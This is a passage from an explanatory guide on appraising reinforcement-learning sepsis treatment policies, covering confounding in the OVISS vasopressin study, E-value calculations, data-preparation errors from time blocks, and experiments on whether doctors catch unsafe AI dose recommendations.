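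Under current practice, 435 of the 1,000 patients died. The estimate from the records is that 370 would die if everyone got the drug. The real number would be 460 (25% of the 650 less sick patients and 85% of the 350 dying ones). The rule would therefore cause 25 extra deaths instead of preventing 65.

The rule would pass all the checks described so far. It follows standard advice, it doesn't leave very low blood pressure untreated, and the effective sample size is 500. The 95% interval for the apparent benefit runs from about 7 to 19 points. With ten times as many patients, the interval would still be wrong, though it would narrow to about 11 to 15 points.

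A reviewer might notice the problem, because an intensive-care doctor would ask why half of the patients with such low blood pressure got no vasopressor. If the notes mention terminal illness or comfort care, 20 random charts from each half would show about 4 dying patients among the treated and 10 among the untreated. The recorded variables may also differ, with more cancer diagnoses in the untreated half, for example. But if doctors judged by how a patient looked and wrote nothing down, the charts from the two halves could look alike. Only a record of that judgement, or a randomised comparison, would then reveal the error.

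### The vasopressin study

Vasopressin is a hormone that doctors add when norepinephrine alone does not keep blood pressure up. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start it, using data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They first checked the policy on 628 other patients from the same hospitals, then evaluated it on 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

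The policy uses 14 measurements, updated hourly for up to 120 hours. Its reward subtracts 20 points for death and adds 1 point for each hour survived, 3 for better organ function, and 1 each for improvements in lactate, blood pressure and norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal from 2025, points out that if only survival time and death are counted, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours.

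At the 227 other hospitals, the policy recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors had given it to, and at an earlier stage of illness:

| | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
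| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The team then checked, hour by hour, whether doctors had done what the policy recommended, and weighted the patients to balance recorded differences. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died. If the odds ratio applied to the whole stay and the policy caused the difference, following the policy would lower the death rate to about 36%. Patients whose care matched also had less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47), but the same odds of needing a ventilator.

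Since doctors gave vasopressin to only 31% of patients, what the records show about its benefits comes from the patients whom doctors picked out for it. Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, and the result weakened in some of them:

- When they added features of the hospital and the intensive-care unit, the odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) in the Pittsburgh data, which supplied 6,251 of the 10,217 patients.
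- When they made later rewards count less, it was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The change was from a factor of 0.99 per hour to 0.95, so a reward one day ahead kept 29% of its weight instead of 79%.
- When they used two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, it was no longer statistically significant.
- When they gave each part of the reward the same weight, it was also no longer significant.

The last three changes each produce a different policy, so the other policies may have been worse. But a review team should still be wary of a benefit that depends on how the developers divided the hours, because no doctor could say beforehand which division was right.

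### The comparison with three simple rules

OVISS is a black box. The team ranked the variables that most influenced it, with time since the onset of shock, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and lactate at the top, but this is an after-the-fact explanation. They also compared doctors' care with three rules that anyone can read:

- Start vasopressin when lactate is above 4 mmol/L.
- Start it when the norepinephrine dose is above 0.7 µg/kg/min.
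- Start it when mean arterial pressure is below 65 and at least 12 hours have passed since the onset of shock.

All three rules had significantly higher odds of death than doctors' usual care, but this comparison is not a fair test of whether readable rules increase deaths. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that the three rules are not clinically relevant because they start the drug so late. They suggest starting it when lactate is above 2, the norepinephrine dose is above 0.25, or six hours have passed since the onset of shock.

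Hidden differences may also have made the simple rules look worse. Patients who get vasopressin at a lactate above 4 are usually very ill, and the recorded variables may capture only part of how ill they are. The team did not compare the black box with a short rule fitted to the same data, so the study does not show whether a readable policy could have done as well.

### Tests that should find nothing

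A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have an effect, so any association must come from bias or chance. Kalimouttou and colleagues used two. The first replaced the outcome with whether death occurred in an odd or even hour, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The second replaced the policy with starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began, and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Both intervals include 1, which the researchers interpret as support for the policy.

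The odd-or-even test does little to detect the kind of bias in the example leaf. Being close to death raises the risk in both odd and even hours. About half of the 185 deaths among treated patients and about half of the 250 among untreated patients would fall in odd hours, so the test would miss the 18 points of bias.

The two-hour rule is a more relevant control because hidden factors could also affect who gets vasopressin at two hours. But starting the drug then might itself help or harm patients, so the correct answer may not be 1.

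A better control would be something that hidden illness can affect but the drug cannot. For the example leaf, the team could compare treated and untreated patients' organ damage on the day before the decision, provided the model had not already used that measure. If the untreated patients already had more organ damage, the two groups were not comparable.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

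A team can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived an upper limit on the bias, which depends on two numbers:

$$B=\frac{R_{UD}\times R_{EU}}{R_{UD}+R_{EU}-1}$$

$R_{UD}$ is how many times the hidden factor multiplies the risk of death, and $R_{EU}$ is how many times more common it is in one treatment group than in the other. In the example leaf, dying patients have up to four times the risk of death (80% against 20%) and are 2.5 times as common among the untreated (50% against 20%). The limit is therefore 4 × 2.5 / 5.5 = 1.82. The risk ratio in the records is 0.37/0.50 = 0.74, so the true ratio could be as high as 0.74 × 1.82 = 1.35. The true ratio is 0.46/0.41 = 1.12, which is below 1.35 but means that treatment raises the risk of death.

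The E-value is the smallest strength that could explain away a result if both numbers were equal. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, it is

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A ratio below 1 has to be inverted before calculating the E-value. The leaf has an E-value of 2.04, and the hidden factor's associations with treatment and with outcome both exceed that value.

OVISS reports an odds ratio, which exaggerates the risk ratio when an outcome is common. For outcomes that affect at least 15% of patients, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root first:

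$$\sqrt{0.81}=0.90,\qquad \frac{1}{0.90}=1.11,\qquad 1.11+\sqrt{1.11\times 0.11}=1.46$$

This matches the published E-value. Without the square root, the E-value would be 1.77, which would make the study look more robust than it is. A team should also calculate the E-value for the end of the interval closest to no effect. Here that end is 0.91, which gives an E-value of about 1.27, so an even weaker hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

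To create a false benefit, a hidden factor must also raise either mortality or the chance of care that matches the policy, and lower the other. For example, it could be more common among patients whose care differed from the policy and make them more likely to die. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that the factor would have to raise both, but such a factor would make the policy look worse than it is.

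### Asking doctors what the records leave out

Whether an E-value of 1.46 is reassuring depends on what the records leave out. The doctors who made the decisions are the best people to ask about this. The team can describe two patients with identical recorded values and ask what would make a doctor start vasopressin in only one of them. It is best to ask before anyone has seen the E-value.

Published criticisms of OVISS already list possible hidden differences between patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues name the source of the infection and the timing of source control, such as draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues add antibiotics, culture results and other vasopressors. The Bottom Line adds heart ultrasound findings, the response to fluid, changes within the hour and capillary refill time (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin).

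For each candidate, doctors then estimate how much it raises the risk of death and how common it was in each group. If a factor multiplies the risk by $R$ and affects a share $p_1$ of patients whose care differed from the policy and $p_0$ of those whose care matched, it biases the risk ratio by

$$\frac{1+p_1(R-1)}{1+p_0(R-1)}$$

Suppose late source control doubles the risk of death and affected a third of the patients whose care differed but a fifth of those whose care matched. The bias would be 1.33/1.20 = 1.11, enough to explain the whole result. The increase in risk (2) and the ratio of the two shares (1.67) are both above the E-value of 1.46, because the E-value is a minimum and most real factors need to be somewhat stronger. A reviewer could check the two shares by reading 100 charts from each group.

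Several weak factors can also add up. Suppose three unrelated factors each raise the risk of death by half and affect 40% of one group and 30% of the other. Each biases the comparison by a factor of only 1.04, but together they bias it by about 1.14. A reviewer who asks only about the most important missing variable can therefore be falsely reassured. For OVISS, the unrecorded factors together are quite plausibly strong enough to explain the result, though nobody has shown this.

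### Two readable rules for the same decision

Hidden differences between patients could also explain results for readable rules. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), one hospital's protocol was to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. Among 155 patients, 30.6% died when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% died when they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds ratio for death when doctors did not follow the protocol was 2.27 (1.08 to 4.85).

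The published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the "followed" group never got vasopressin. They counted as treated correctly because their norepinephrine dose stayed below 0.25, usually a sign of milder shock. Adjusting for severity removes some of this advantage, but perhaps not all. The E-value is 2.38 for the estimate but only 1.24 for the lower limit. De Nadal rightly warns against concluding that following the protocol saved lives.

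Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, learned a treatment tree from 2,415 patients at the Boston hospital. It chooses between norepinephrine alone and adding either vasopressin or epinephrine (adrenaline):

| Highest vasopressor dose in the previous six hours | Further condition | Recommendation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
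| Up to 0.16 µg/kg/min | Aged 60 or under | Norepinephrine alone | 401 |
| Up to 0.16 µg/kg/min | Over 60 | Add epinephrine | 792 |
| Above 0.16 µg/kg/min | Mean pressure up to 57 | Add vasopressin | 440 |
| Above 0.16 µg/kg/min | Mean pressure above 57 | Add epinephrine | 782 |

A clinician can spot a problem by reading this tree. Epinephrine carries a risk of heart attack, and the tree recommends it for older patients, who are more likely to have heart disease. The team raises this objection itself and presents the tree as a summary of the data, not as advice for doctors.

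The line about vasopressin is harder to judge by reading, although adding a second drug when the dose is already high and the pressure is still very low looks sensible. Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, and the records only partly capture how fast the patient is declining. In-hospital mortality was 53.8% among patients who got vasopressin and 38.1% among those on norepinephrine alone. After adjustment for 24 recorded variables, the estimated difference in deaths within 14 days was only 1.6 points. If recorded differences between patients explain most of a 16-point gap, unrecorded ones could easily explain a few points more.

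The epinephrine result shows why a team also needs the E-value for the interval. For patients on low doses, adding epinephrine seemed to lower mortality by 10.9 points. The E-value was 2.19, so a hidden difference between patients would have to be stronger than any variable the team had measured to explain this estimate. But the interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.0 points higher, so its E-value is 1.0, and chance alone could explain the benefit. Across all patients, epinephrine appeared to lower mortality by 9.7 points in Boston but raise it by 0.7 points in a second database, though the second estimate had a very wide interval.

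The team also redrew the Boston sample 2,000 times and learned a new tree each time. The most common variable for the first question came up in only about 20% of the trees.

### Hidden factors in a series of decisions

Hidden differences do more damage when a policy makes many decisions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how strongly a hidden factor can influence doctors' choices. For two treatments, drug (1) or no drug (0), the limit is

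$$\frac{\mu(1\mid h,u)}{\mu(0\mid h,u)}\times\frac{\mu(0\mid h,u')}{\mu(1\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma$$

Here $\mu$ is current practice, $h$ is the patient's recorded history, and $u$ and $u'$ are two values of the hidden factor. If two patients have the same record, the odds that one gets the drug can be at most $\Gamma$ times the odds for the other. If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example leaf, the odds of getting the drug are 400:250 for less sick patients and 100:250 for dying ones, so $\Gamma$ = 1.6/0.4 = 4.

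Namkoong and colleagues show how the bias grows with each decision. Suppose half of all patients will survive and half will die whatever doctors do, and doctors have a vague sense of who will survive. With $\Gamma=2$, they give the drug to 59% of the future survivors and 41% of the others at each decision. After one decision, survivors outnumber deaths among the treated by 1.4 to 1. Among patients who got the drug at all 13 decisions of an average sepsis stay, the ratio is $2^{13/2}$, or about 90 to 1. A policy of always giving the drug therefore appears to save almost everyone, even though the drug has no effect.

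The team concludes that evaluations from old records are almost always open to doubt if hidden factors can affect every decision. They therefore also study cases where a hidden factor affects only one known decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. Their method finds the worst average outcome compatible with the records and a chosen $\Gamma$.

The example leaf has only one decision, so the worst case is easy to calculate. The treated patients' odds of death are 0.37/0.63 = 0.59. If the untreated patients had got the drug, their odds could have been up to $\Gamma$ times as high. At $\Gamma=1.7$ their odds reach 1, a death rate of 50%, the same as their actual rate without the drug. Above 1.7, the records no longer show that treating everyone is better than current practice. Doctors can compare this value with how they prescribe, because it means giving the drug to about 57%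 of the patients who look better and 43% of those who look worse. If they say the difference is larger than that, the recommendation isn't safe to rely on.

Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis patients with up to five decisions. When the true $\Gamma$ was 5, the method could show that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed value up to 5.6, while a cruder bound could show this only up to 1.75. In a simulated comparison of two programmes for children with autism who speak very little, the standard evaluation ranked the worse programme higher, and the new bounds correctly showed that hidden differences could explain that ranking.

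Simulations are a favourable test because the researchers could ensure that only one decision was confounded. Doctors treating low blood pressure reassess the patient every hour, so hidden factors probably affect most of their decisions. The method is hard to extend even to two to five confounded decisions. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with much longer series of decisions, but demonstrates this on a simulated grid instead of patients. Testing a readable policy one line at a time also helps here, if the line applies to each patient only once.

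### Comparing the records with randomised trials

Randomisation balances hidden factors on average, so several trials of vasopressin provide a useful comparison with the records. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 28-day mortality in the VASST trial was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% with norepinephrine alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. The OVISS result corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, a larger benefit than the trials' best estimate but within their interval.

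OVISS, however, is about when to start vasopressin. One argument for starting early came from the less severely ill patients in VASST. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* reports that 26.5% of them died with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. Patient records also seemed to support an early start. *Timing of vasopressin initiation and mortality in patients with septic shock* (Xu, Cai and Zheng, 2023) compared patients who started vasopressin at low and high norepinephrine doses. A European Society of Intensive Care Medicine commentary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), says that the low-dose group had a lower risk of death and that OVISS further supports this finding.

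The two studies do not independently confirm each other, though, because both used records from the same Boston hospital, and in both, patients who started late may have been sicker in ways that were not recorded. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used that hospital's records, but they estimated that among patients on low doses, mortality was 7.3 points higher, not lower, after early vasopressin (0.5 points lower to 15.6 higher).

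The VASSPR trial has since tested the timing directly. It compared hospital recommendations to start vasopressin early or late in 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Sepsis*, a Europa Press report from October 2026, says that 28-day survival, time in hospital and other measures of recovery were similar in the two groups. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with an early start.

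The OVISS policy chooses a starting time for each patient, but it recommends vasopressin for 87% of them, typically within a few hours, which is close to a general recommendation to start early. So although VASSPR did not test OVISS itself, the trial makes a large benefit from the policy much less likely. It also makes hidden differences between patients a more likely explanation for the odds ratio of 0.81.

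The evidence on kidneys is another reason for caution, because it makes the odds ratio of 0.47 in OVISS look implausibly favorable. The VANISH trial found that early vasopressin did not increase days free of kidney failure, though it could not rule out an important effect. A study of patients with cirrhosis, *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk*, found no reduction in kidney replacement therapy either.

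Trials provide less evidence about learned policies for fluids. The CLASSIC and CLOVERS trials found no clear benefit from restricting fluids, but they measured average effects, which can hide opposite effects in different patients. Suppose 40% of patients die with generous fluids, and restricting fluids lowers this to 37% in half of them and raises it to 43% in the other half. A trial would find no difference, yet a policy that restricted fluids only in the half who benefit would lower overall mortality to 38.5%. The AI Clinician also advises less fluid on average, so any benefit probably has to come from choosing the right patients, and observational data are least reliable for this kind of choice.

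Reviews that combine many studies have mixed findings on early vasopressors in general. A 2025 meta-analysis cited by Zhang, Han and colleagues found a risk ratio of 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99) in favour of an early start, based on low-certainty evidence. *Extremely early initiation of vasopressors might not decrease short-term mortality* pooled randomised trials with observational studies and reached the more cautious conclusion in its title. A review team should ask for separate results from the two kinds of study, because a pooled estimate can carry over confounding from the observational ones.

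A team can also test a learned policy on existing trial data by selecting the patients who fall into a leaf and comparing those randomly assigned to each treatment. This is easier with a readable policy because the trial only needs to have recorded the few variables on the path to that leaf. If a leaf covered a fifth of the patients in a trial as large as VASSPR, it would include about 400 from each arm, and the 95% interval for the difference in mortality would extend about 7 points either way. That is too wide to detect a harm of 5 points reliably, but it would usually be narrow enough to show that a claimed benefit of 13 points is false.

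## Finding faults in how the records were prepared

Blood pressure readings in a patient's chart may be minutes apart, and blood tests half a day apart. Before an algorithm learns from these records, developers usually divide each hospital stay into blocks of equal length and give every variable one value per block. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of learned treatment policies and found that 43 used data prepared this way.

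Mistakes in preparing the records change what a rule refers to without changing its wording. For example, "mean arterial pressure below 65" can refer to the last reading before the doctor acted, or to an average that includes readings from hours afterwards.

### A dose and its effect in the same block

Suppose a patient's hourly pressure readings between 04:00 and 08:00 are 74, 72, 70 and 68. At 08:10 the pressure is 54, and at 08:20 a doctor starts norepinephrine. The next readings are 68, 72 and 74, and the pressure then stays at 75 all afternoon. With four-hour blocks, the dose belongs to the block from 08:00 to 12:00. What the algorithm learns from it depends on which readings the developers pair with it:

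| Pressure that counts as the patient's state | State | Treatment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the same block | 67 | Vasopressor | 75 |
| Average of the previous block | 71 | Vasopressor | 67 |
| Last reading before the dose | 54 | Vasopressor | 68 |

Only the last row describes the doctor's decision. At 08:20, nobody could have known the average of 67, because three of its four readings came later.

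Recording a patient's state as an average over the same time block in which treatment is given can reverse a result even without confounding. Suppose 200 patients have a blood pressure of 54 and a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Of the 100 treated patients, 70 respond and 7 of them die, while 18 of the 30 who do not respond die. Of the 100 untreated patients, 40 die. The drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 25%. But if pressure is averaged over the block, the responders move above 65, and the only treated patients left below 65 are the 30 who did not respond. Their death rate is 60%, so the drug appears to raise mortality by 20 points.

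The responders now look like patients with mildly low pressure who got a vasopressor, and only 10% of them died. If 15% of untreated patients whose pressure really was about 67 die, the algorithm will recommend the drug for patients at that pressure too. A reviewer would probably object to a rule that withheld vasopressors below 65, but might accept "start a vasopressor between 65 and 70" as cautious.

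Testing the policy on other patients does not reveal the fault if developers prepare those patients' records with the same code. The test data would again show death rates of 60% and 40%, even if they came from another hospital. A larger effective sample size or E-value does not rule out the fault either, because both are calculated from the prepared data.

### Cause and effect in reverse

A common remedy is to take the patient's state from the previous block, so that it cannot contain the effect of the dose. But the fall in pressure that prompted the treatment then looks like its result. In the second row of the table, the patient appears to have had a pressure of 71, received a vasopressor and got worse.

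Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin, using records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous infusions at the Boston hospital. They found about 41,400 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, or a low reading by a decrease or a stop. Taking the state from the previous block reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs, and longer blocks reversed more.

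The share is high because staff respond quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading. If blocks start at arbitrary times, two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour block 77% of the time (1 − 14/60) and in the same four-hour block 94% of the time. Shorter blocks therefore help only if they are short compared with the time doctors take to act.

Averaging also hides dangerous values. Glucose readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L in one block average 6, which is normal, although the patient had low glucose that needed treatment. Averaging likewise replaces the different doses given within a block with a single dose that nobody chose.

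### A trial in simulated patients

To test whether these distortions lead to worse treatment, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. They used 18 of its 30 virtual patients for training, 6 for choosing settings and 6 for the final test. A competent but imperfect policy adjusted the patients' insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team recorded the policy's decisions and prepared the data in four ways: with the original timing, with a separate decision every ten minutes, in two-hour blocks, and in four-hour blocks.

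The version with the original timing needs only a small change to the learning formula. The target for one recorded decision becomes

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,\hat q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the total reward collected in between. Later rewards then lose weight according to the time that has really passed, and not according to the number of rows in a table.

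The team trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and used the resulting policies to treat the test patients. One algorithm only imitated the recorded decisions. The two designed to improve on those decisions did best with the original timing, where they clearly beat the policy that had generated the data. With four-hour blocks, all three did worse than that policy, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing.

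Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the failure. On data in blocks, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A hospital that relied on this evaluation could have started a trial of a policy worse than current practice.

Evaluation was fairly accurate for the ten-minute version, but the policies still did poorly overall. Frost and colleagues suggest that the policies had learned to choose each dose as if it could be corrected ten minutes later, when in fact a dose could run for two hours.

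The 60% figure may not carry over to sepsis. The simulated policies had only four inputs, so losing detail in one may have done more damage than it would with dozens. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The team also did not test algorithms that first build a model of how patients move between states, as the AI Clinician does. The evaluation's failure is harder to dismiss, because the true result is known in a simulator. In the review, 45 of the 50 studies had evaluated their policies only on old records.

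### One, two, four or eight hours

Most sepsis policies use four-hour blocks because the AI Clinician did. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, ten of which used only four-hour blocks. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, pairing the patient's condition in each block with the treatment given in the next. Because policies tested on different data are hard to compare, they also scored each policy on data cut into each of the other lengths.

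The table shows the policies from the more stable learning method. A score of 100 means every patient survives, and clinicians scored 94.1. The effective sample size is in brackets.

| Block length used to learn the policy | Score on one-hour data | Score on four-hour data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 94.9 (163) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 94.9 (163) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 94.9 (162) |
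| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 94.4 (144) |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable policies overall, but the evidence that they were better is thin. On one-hour data, the four-hour policy scored highest, though with the smallest effective sample size, and the 95% intervals of all four policies overlap. On four-hour data, the policies' scores barely differ. The pattern changed with the other learning method, and one of the highest scores (96.9) was based on an effective sample size of 2.2.

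Shorter blocks also make estimates less certain, because more decision points mean a smaller effective sample size. In the final test, the effective sample size was at most 50 on one-hour data but above 300 on eight-hour data for the more stable method.

The study cannot show which length is safest for patients, because nobody knows the true value of any of these policies. The test data were also all in blocks, so the kind of error that Frost and colleagues found in the simulator could affect every score in the table.

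### Old values and missing values

Many blocks contain no new blood test. Developers usually fill the gap with the last result, a method called carrying forward. Suppose a patient's lactate is 4.0 mmol/L at 06:00 and 1.8 at the next test, at 18:00. The prepared data show 4.0 in all three blocks between the tests. A rule that recommends fluid when lactate is above 2 would do so three times based on one blood sample, even if the patient had recovered by noon.

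Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019), in *Missingness as Stability*, point out that researchers who carry values forward typically don't record which values they filled in. This discards useful information, because doctors often repeat a test when they are worried and skip it when a patient seems stable. Policies that used this information did consistently better in their off-policy evaluation. But such policies depend on local testing habits, and may do worse in a hospital where doctors routinely order lactate every four hours.

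*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses four-hour blocks for its sepsis policy and fills each missing value with the patient's last measurement or, if there is none, the median. A patient whose doctors saw no reason to test lactate then gets the median lactate of tested patients, who were probably sicker.

The developers checked their preparation by adding a column of random numbers and measuring how much each variable helped predict treatment. This check can expose a useless variable, but not one that contains information from after the treatment decision. For example, a blood pressure reading that already reflects the drug's effect would probably predict the drug very well.

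The training data also included synthetic patient histories, added because some treatments appeared in few records. When a team counts the patients whose records support a recommendation, it should leave out the synthetic ones.

A readable rule can state how recent a value must be. "Lactate above 2 in a sample from the last four hours" is only slightly longer than "lactate above 2", and it forces the developers to decide what happens when there is no recent sample.

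### Where the data stop

The AI Clinician's data end after 20 blocks, even for patients who are still in intensive care. Ji and colleagues found that the published code then adds a final step straight to survival or death at 90 days, as if every remaining patient had left at that moment. The model cannot represent that these endings belong only to the last block, so it overestimates the chance that a stay ends earlier. This helps explain the simulated patients who left intensive care within hours.

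The code also records the highest vasopressor dose in each block, so a patient who came off the drug 20 minutes into the last block is recorded as still on it at discharge. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from such cases that discharge on vasopressors is normal.

The program also set the recommendation to "no treatment" for any patient state in which doctors had given no single treatment at least five times. This default marks missing evidence, but in the printed policy it looks the same as a recommendation the algorithm learned from hundreds of patients. A review team should ask for a different label, such as "no data, doctor decides".

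### Using the policy in an emergency department

A hospital may want to use a sepsis policy from intensive care in its emergency department, where patients arrive earlier in their illness. The same rule can mean something different there because its inputs are produced differently. A patient who arrived ten minutes ago has no lactate result, no four-hour urine output and perhaps no record of fluid given in the ambulance. If the software fills in a normal median for the missing lactate, a patient in shock may look fairly well.

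Block length also matters in emergency care. The guideline's first fluid dose is due within three hours, so one four-hour block can cover the whole period in which emergency doctors make their main decisions. Sun and Tang kept only patients with at least eight hours of data. This makes sense for comparing block lengths but leaves out anyone who died or left sooner. If the next review comes later than it would in intensive care, a dose may also run for longer than was assumed in the policy's training data, as in the simulator.

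Before any such transfer, the team should sample emergency patients and count how many of the rule's inputs were available when doctors made their first decision. A nurse or doctor could do this from the charts for a rule with three or four variables. A policy with more than 100 inputs would need a data specialist, and many of the values would probably be missing.

### What the team should ask for

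The team needs a plain account of when each variable was known. For a blood test, it should give the time of the sample, the time the result reached the doctor, how long the software carries the value forward, and what value it substitutes when there is no result. For a drug, it should distinguish the time the dose started from the time someone entered it, and show whether the data contain the total, average or highest dose.

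A data specialist has to use the code itself to write this account of how the records were prepared, because the published description may not match it. Ji and colleagues found that the AI Clinician's code used data from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it, whereas the window described in the paper was 24 hours before to 48 hours after. Clinicians can then use the account to check whether a doctor could have known each variable's value at the time of the decision.

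Clinicians should also rebuild a few patient timelines by hand, listing the readings, results and doses from the chart in the order staff learned of them or gave them. The data specialist then prints the rows the algorithm received for the same patients, and together they compare the rows with the timelines. The best hours to check are those when a treatment started, stopped or changed sharply, because events recorded in the wrong order show up there. Checking the patient in the first table would take a few minutes, and it would be hard to miss a pressure of 67 or 71 in the rows where the chart shows 54.

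Checking a few timelines is enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. If a fault affects 70% of treatment changes, the chance that none of three randomly chosen changes has it is less than 3%. If it affects 5%, the chance that none of ten has it is about 60%. A data specialist can search for rarer faults automatically, for example by listing every row in which a value is later than the dose it is supposed to explain.

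Finally, the team should ask a data specialist for a rerun with different time steps, like the two-hour version that weakened the vasopressin result. One version should keep the original decision times, since blocks of different lengths can all share the same fault. Another could keep the block length but start each block an hour later. The recommendations should hardly change in response to that shift, because the patients are the same.

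With a readable policy, the specialist can compare the versions line by line, and clinicians can judge whether the differences matter. A threshold that moves from 65 to 64 is harmless. If a line switches from fluids to vasopressors because the blocks start at 09:00 instead of 08:00, the team should remove that line and leave the decision to the doctor.

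## How reliably clinicians spot bad recommendations

Most of the checks described so far depend on a clinician's judgement, whether of a line in a rule, a patient's chart or a threshold that moved when the blocks shifted. Clinicians can accept bad advice, often because they trust a system more than it deserves (over-reliance), or reject good advice because it is unfamiliar. An experiment has to measure both errors, because a clinician could avoid either one entirely by rejecting or accepting every recommendation.

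Nearly all the experiments with clinicians test bedside review of single recommendations. There is much less evidence on how well clinicians review a whole rule.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports an experiment in a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 cases, and chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for each patient. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could change the doses or ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors judged individual recommendations without seeing any rules.

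The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which called for an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%), so about 13 got through. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations on a real ward were unsafe, doctors stopping them at these rates would block about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones, so only 13% of those they stopped would be unsafe. But stopping a safe recommendation isn't always a mistake, because sepsis has no agreed best dose and the doctor may have had a better plan.

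If requests for senior help count as catching the error, the figure rises from 83% to 92%. The team reasonably assumes that a senior colleague would usually reject the advice. But the doctors had wanted senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, and asking at that rate would by itself raise the figure to about 90%. The paper's abstract compares the 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. Doctors asked for senior help after 36% of safe recommendations, so counting those requests would make the figure for safe advice at least 36%.

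A real policy's errors would probably be harder to catch. The team acknowledges that the extreme doses in its study may have made the doctors look better at spotting bad recommendations than they are. The doctors also had about seven minutes per patient and no other work waiting, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients.

Doctors who reject a dangerous dose can still move towards it. They changed their prescriptions in 46% of all cases after seeing the advice. They moved about the same share of the distance from their first dose to the recommended one whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Unsafe recommendations were further from the first dose, so the vasopressor dose changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. A change of 0.08 is about a third of the norepinephrine dose at which the hospital protocol described earlier added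 vasopressin. The doctors who moved most tended to be those who also asked for help.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous treatment to accepting it, but a junior member of a review team may face more pressure than this from senior colleagues.

### What doctors do with explanations

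Developers often hope that after-the-fact explanations will help doctors catch bad advice. In the simulated ward, the screen showed four explanations with every recommendation, including a ranking of influential variables and the past cases that supposedly shaped the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors looked.

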